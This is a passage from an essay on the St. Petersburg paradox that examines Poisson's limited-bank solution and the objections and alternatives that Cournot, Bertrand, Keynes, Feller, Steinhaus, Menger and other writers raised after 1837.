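Poisson also did not need moral expectation as a reason to avoid gambling. Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that no reasonable man would risk even five francs on the game, yet his own rule lets a man with 200 francs stake more than eight. Poisson's rule allows even higher stakes, but he did not recommend playing at them. In § 24 he acknowledges that moral expectation gives reasons to avoid even fair games, but doubts that these are the best reasons. The argument he calls unanswerable is that gambling, once it is more than an amusement, creates nothing of value, and winners can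 profit only from the losers' misfortune.

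## Objections and defences since 1837

### Cournot's lottery

The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot dedicated a book to Poisson's memory in 1841. Two years later, in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, he criticised Poisson by name for his treatment of the St. Petersburg game.

Cournot's players throw dice instead of tossing a coin, but the chance of winning on each throw is still one half. The prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 francs and so on, as in Cramer's version, and the banker has 50 million francs. This is Poisson's example with every amount halved, so the fair stake is half of 27.49 francs, or about 13.75. Cournot gives 13.5 francs, which would be right if, whenever the prize exceeded his fortune, the banker paid only the largest prize he could cover, 33,554,432 francs, instead of everything he had.

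He preferred this answer to moral expectation, whose rules he considered arbitrary, but he did not think it fully explained the difficulty. He thought Poisson had confused the proper value of a thing with its value when a particular debtor owes it.

To separate the two, Cournot imagined a public lottery guaranteed by the state. Ticket 1 pays 1 franc if the first win comes on the first throw, ticket 2 pays 2 francs if it comes on the second, ticket 3 pays 4 francs if it comes on the third, and so on. Someone who buys one ticket of each number has the same prospects as the player in the original game. Every ticket has an expectation of half a franc. Cournot thought the low numbers would sell easily, even for more than half a franc, but that the lottery would eventually reach a number almost nobody wanted and would stop selling it.

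The old French state lottery offered a bet on five numbers that paid a million times the stake, although the chance of winning was 1 in 43,949,268. The lottery eventually dropped the bet, and Cournot thought one possible reason was that too few people played. He believed nobody would want to trade in a chance as small as 1 in 100 million or 1 in a billion.

These limits imply a price for the game. If buyers refuse any chance below 1 in 100 million, they will buy the first 26 tickets, worth 13 francs in total. If they refuse any chance below 1 in a billion, they will buy 29 tickets, worth 14.50 francs. Both figures are close to the 13.75 francs that follow from the banker's fortune, so we cannot use the price in this example to decide which explanation is right. The two explanations differ more when the banker is poorer. If he has only 100 francs, the fair stake at Cournot's prizes falls to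 about 4.28 francs, but Cournot's limit gives the same price as before because the chances of winning have not changed.

Cournot defined a fair price as the one that free competition between buyers and sellers would set. But competing buyers would pay less for a promise from someone who might not keep it, and in Poisson's game A can buy the promise only from B. The state's guarantee is also limited, since no state could pay the roughly 563 trillion francs that ticket 50 promises. Cournot's lottery avoids this problem only because it stops selling tickets long before ticket 50.

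Still, he was right that Poisson's answer applies only to a banker who might run out of money. For a banker who could pay every prize, Cournot replied that nobody would buy the late tickets. That may well be true, but it does not show that the tickets are worth less than half a franc each.

### Grains of sand

In his *Calcul des probabilités* (1888–89), the mathematician Joseph Bertrand suggested playing for grains of sand or molecules of hydrogen instead of money. The banker could then easily pay the prize in any game likely to occur, yet the stake under the ordinary rule would still be an infinite number of grains. According to Bru's *Les leçons de calcul des probabilités de Joseph Bertrand*, the book was probably the probability textbook that later authors discussed and copied most until 1940. The economist John Maynard Keynes repeated Bertrand's argument in 1921 and added that a banker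 who could pay every prize in money is hard but possible to imagine.

Poisson's formula works in any unit, as long as the banker's fortune and the prizes are in the same one. Suppose the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on in centimes instead of francs. A banker with 100 million francs has 10 billion centimes, so β rises from 26 to 33 and the fair stake is 34.16 centimes. The stake rises by less than 7 units, but its value falls from 27.49 francs to about a third of a franc.

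If the game is played for hydrogen molecules, the fair stake is worth practically nothing. A gram contains about 3 × 10^23 molecules, and the fair stake against a banker who owns one gram is about 79 molecules. If he owned a mass of hydrogen equal to the sun's, it would be about 190.

Bertrand's example is therefore weaker than it looks. If the units are worthless, a player has no reason to refuse to stake a thousand of them, so there is no refusal to explain. If they are valuable enough for him to care about losing a thousand, the banker again cannot afford the prizes due after a long run of tosses. Keynes's remark is harder to answer, because he asks us to imagine an unlimited fortune in ordinary money.

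### Why people refuse a fair price

Poisson's formula no longer justifies A in risking a thousand francs, but most people would hesitate to stake even 27. At that price, as at Fontaine's, the player loses money in 15 games out of 16. More than half of the fair stake of 27.49 francs comes from games in which the first 13 tosses are all tails, which happens in only one game in 8,192.

The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in 1980 that few of us would pay even $25. This is so close to Poisson's figure that it might suggest people already allow for the bank's limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a casino ended the game after 25 tosses, the largest prize would be only $33,554,432 and the game would be worth exactly $25.

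But Hacking meant that most people would pay less than $25, and the banker's fortune does not explain lower offers very well. If someone offers 10 francs only because he doubts that the banker can pay more, he must think that the banker owns just 512 francs, which few people would think of a casino.

Neugebauer varied the length of the game in an experiment and found support for another explanation, Nicolas Bernoulli's view that people neglect very small probabilities. In a short game the banker can afford every prize, so doubts about his solvency cannot explain a low offer. But many people pay more than the expected value of a lottery ticket for a tiny chance of a large prize, so they do not always ignore such chances.

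Keynes thought people refuse to pay a high price for the game partly because they doubt that the banker will pay, do not know what they would do with so much money, and do not believe they will win it. But he thought the main reason was the risk, since a player who pays a high price is almost certain to lose most of it. His explanation seems more plausible than any based on the bank alone. It is consistent with Poisson's calculation, because paying a fair price can still be imprudent.

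### Playing many times

Historians of probability have not treated Poisson's answer as final. Bru, Bru and Chung (2009), in *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale*, write that the problem still had no really satisfactory mathematical solution when the French mathematician Émile Borel took it up in the twentieth century. Oscar Sheynin, who translated Poisson's book into English in 2013, calls the discussion in § 25 "unsatisfactory" in his preface but gives no reason there.

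Sheynin's preface to his translation of Cournot, from the same year, suggests what he thought was missing. He finds Cournot's treatment of the game interesting but complains that it omits Condorcet's 1784 argument for considering many games. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal took the same view in 1951.

If the banker starts every game with 100 million francs, A's average prize in Poisson's game eventually settles near the expectation, as it would in an ordinary game, but this takes a very long time. The standard deviation of the prize, a measure of how far single results typically lie from the average, is about 16,800 francs. To bring the standard deviation of his average prize down to 1 franc, A would have to play about 283 million games, which would take more than 500 years at one game a minute.

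Repeated play can also provide a price without a limit on the bank. Csörgő and Simons (1993) describe two such methods in *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, using the same scale of prizes as Poisson. The first comes from William Feller, who set the price of each game at log₂ n when the player buys n games. A player would pay 10 francs each for 1,024 games and 20 francs each for about a million. Feller proved that as n grows, the ratio of total winnings to total price is increasingly likely to be close to 1.

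Feller's price depends on how many games A plays, while Poisson's depends on how much B owns. Feller's reaches Poisson's 27.49 francs at about 188 million games. Feller's rule is no use for a single game, because it gives a price of log₂ 1, which is zero, and nobody would sell the game for nothing.

Hugo Steinhaus proposed the other method in 1949, which is to change the price from game to game. The player pays 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 francs and so on. In the long run, half of the payments are 2 francs, a quarter are 4 and an eighth are 8, which are also the frequencies of the prizes. Steinhaus thought that an ordinary person would accept these terms, even though such a person would usually offer less than 20 ducats as a fixed price. However, both the player and the banker would need unlimited money, since the payments eventually exceed any fortune.

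Csörgő and Simons think the game is paradoxical mainly because no fixed number is a fair price for playing it once. Poisson provides such a number when the banker's fortune is known. If the banker could pay any prize, repetition would give a price only for a series of games.

### Whether anyone can offer the game

Several twentieth-century writers doubted that anyone could seriously offer the game. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1960 that no trade would take place, because no player would pay as much as the banker would have to ask. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked in the title of a 1972 paper whether the paradox was "a con game".

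According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1983 called anyone who offers the game a liar, for pretending to have "an indefinitely large bank". Jeffrey also considered a government that could print enough money for any prize, but argued that the resulting inflation would reduce what the money could buy, so the expected utility would still be finite.

The encyclopedia rejects the charge that a banker who offers the game is lying. He might offer it sincerely without noticing that he could not pay some of the prizes, or he might know this and take the risk. People make bets they cannot cover, and we do not usually say afterwards that they never made them. This seems right, but Poisson's calculation applies equally to a promise made in good faith.

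The philosopher Michael Clark suggested that a casino could record an enormous win as credit instead of paying it at once. The casino would then formally keep its promise, but the player could spend only as much of the credit as the casino could eventually redeem. Any credit beyond that would be a debt the casino could not pay, so Poisson's calculation would still apply.

A more serious objection is that a game with a limited bank is no longer the St. Petersburg game. On this view, Poisson priced a different game and did not solve the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this position and adds that limits on money or time are irrelevant when testing a theory of rational choice. It also argues that an infinite expectation is conceivable, because we can imagine a cash machine that produces any sum its owner types in, as often as he likes, and we understand why no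 finite price for it would be too high.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what one wants to know. Poisson corrected the gains that go into the sum and did not change the rules of play. He has answered the complaint that, under the ordinary rule, people should hand over all their money to a real banker.

But a critic who asks whether the rule gives acceptable advice in every imaginable case can stipulate that the banker is able to pay, and then Poisson's argument no longer applies. A defender of the rule could accept the strange result, as Clark does, and agree that no finite price would be too high. The alternative is to change the rule, for example by putting a limit on utility.

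### Prizes other than money

Limiting the bank works in some cases where Daniel Bernoulli's theory of utility fails. Suppose the prize for heads on toss n is 10 to the power 2^n, so that the first three prizes are 100, 10,000 and 100 million francs. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, it doubles with each further toss while the probability halves, so the expected utility is infinite.

Poisson's banker with 100 million francs can pay the first three prizes in full. After that, A receives 100 million francs whichever toss brings heads. The fair stake is therefore

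100/2 + 10,000/4 + 100,000,000/8 + 100,000,000/8 = 25,002,550 francs.

This is a lot of money, but A has one chance in four of winning 100 million. However fast the promised prizes grow, his expectation can never exceed the banker's fortune.

A different version of the game offers prizes in utility itself, with 2 units for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The idea goes back to the mathematician Karl Menger, who argued in 1934 that the only way to resolve the paradox was to assume an upper limit on utility. This version avoids Poisson's argument only if the prizes can be something other than money, because the banker's fortune limits how much utility he can provide with money. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann argued in 1977 that they could be, giving religious and aesthetic experiences as examples.

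A defender of Poisson could reply that nobody can supply unlimited amounts of these things either. This may be true, but it is much harder to establish than a limit on a banker's money. Menger's solution does not need this assumption, because an upper limit on utility makes the expectation finite whatever the prizes are and whoever provides them. But it is not obvious that utility has such a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who has had enough ice cream can still enjoy Mozart. Having enough of one good does not mean that nothing else could make life better.

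### When the player does not know the bank

Poisson assumes that B's fortune is b francs, but A may not know b. Neither Poisson nor Cournot works out the stake in that case, though Poisson's formula is enough to do it. A averages the fair stakes for all the fortunes B might have, weighting each stake by the probability of that fortune.

If A is certain that B has no more than some fixed amount, the fair stake is finite. But if A thinks there is one chance in a million that B can pay any prize, each toss adds at least a millionth of a franc to A's expectation. With no limit on the number of tosses, the fair stake is then infinite, and the same is true for any fixed probability above zero.

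The stake can be infinite even if A is sure that B's fortune is finite. Suppose that, for every whole number k from 1 upward, A gives a probability of 1/k to B having at least 2^k francs. B can then pay the prize for toss k in full with probability 1/k, so this toss adds at least 1/k franc to the expectation. The total is at least

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

which grows beyond every finite amount. If the probabilities are 1/k² instead, the fair stake is finite and lies between 2.64 and 3.65 francs.

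The probabilities 1/k are far too high for any real banker, since they give one chance in a thousand that B has at least 2^1000 francs. Their sum also grows so slowly that it takes about 490 billion terms to reach 27.49. For an ordinary bet, A can reasonably rule out such fortunes because the world's wealth is limited. But he must either rule them out completely or give them probabilities that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge, and he must give an unlimited bank a probability of exactly zero.
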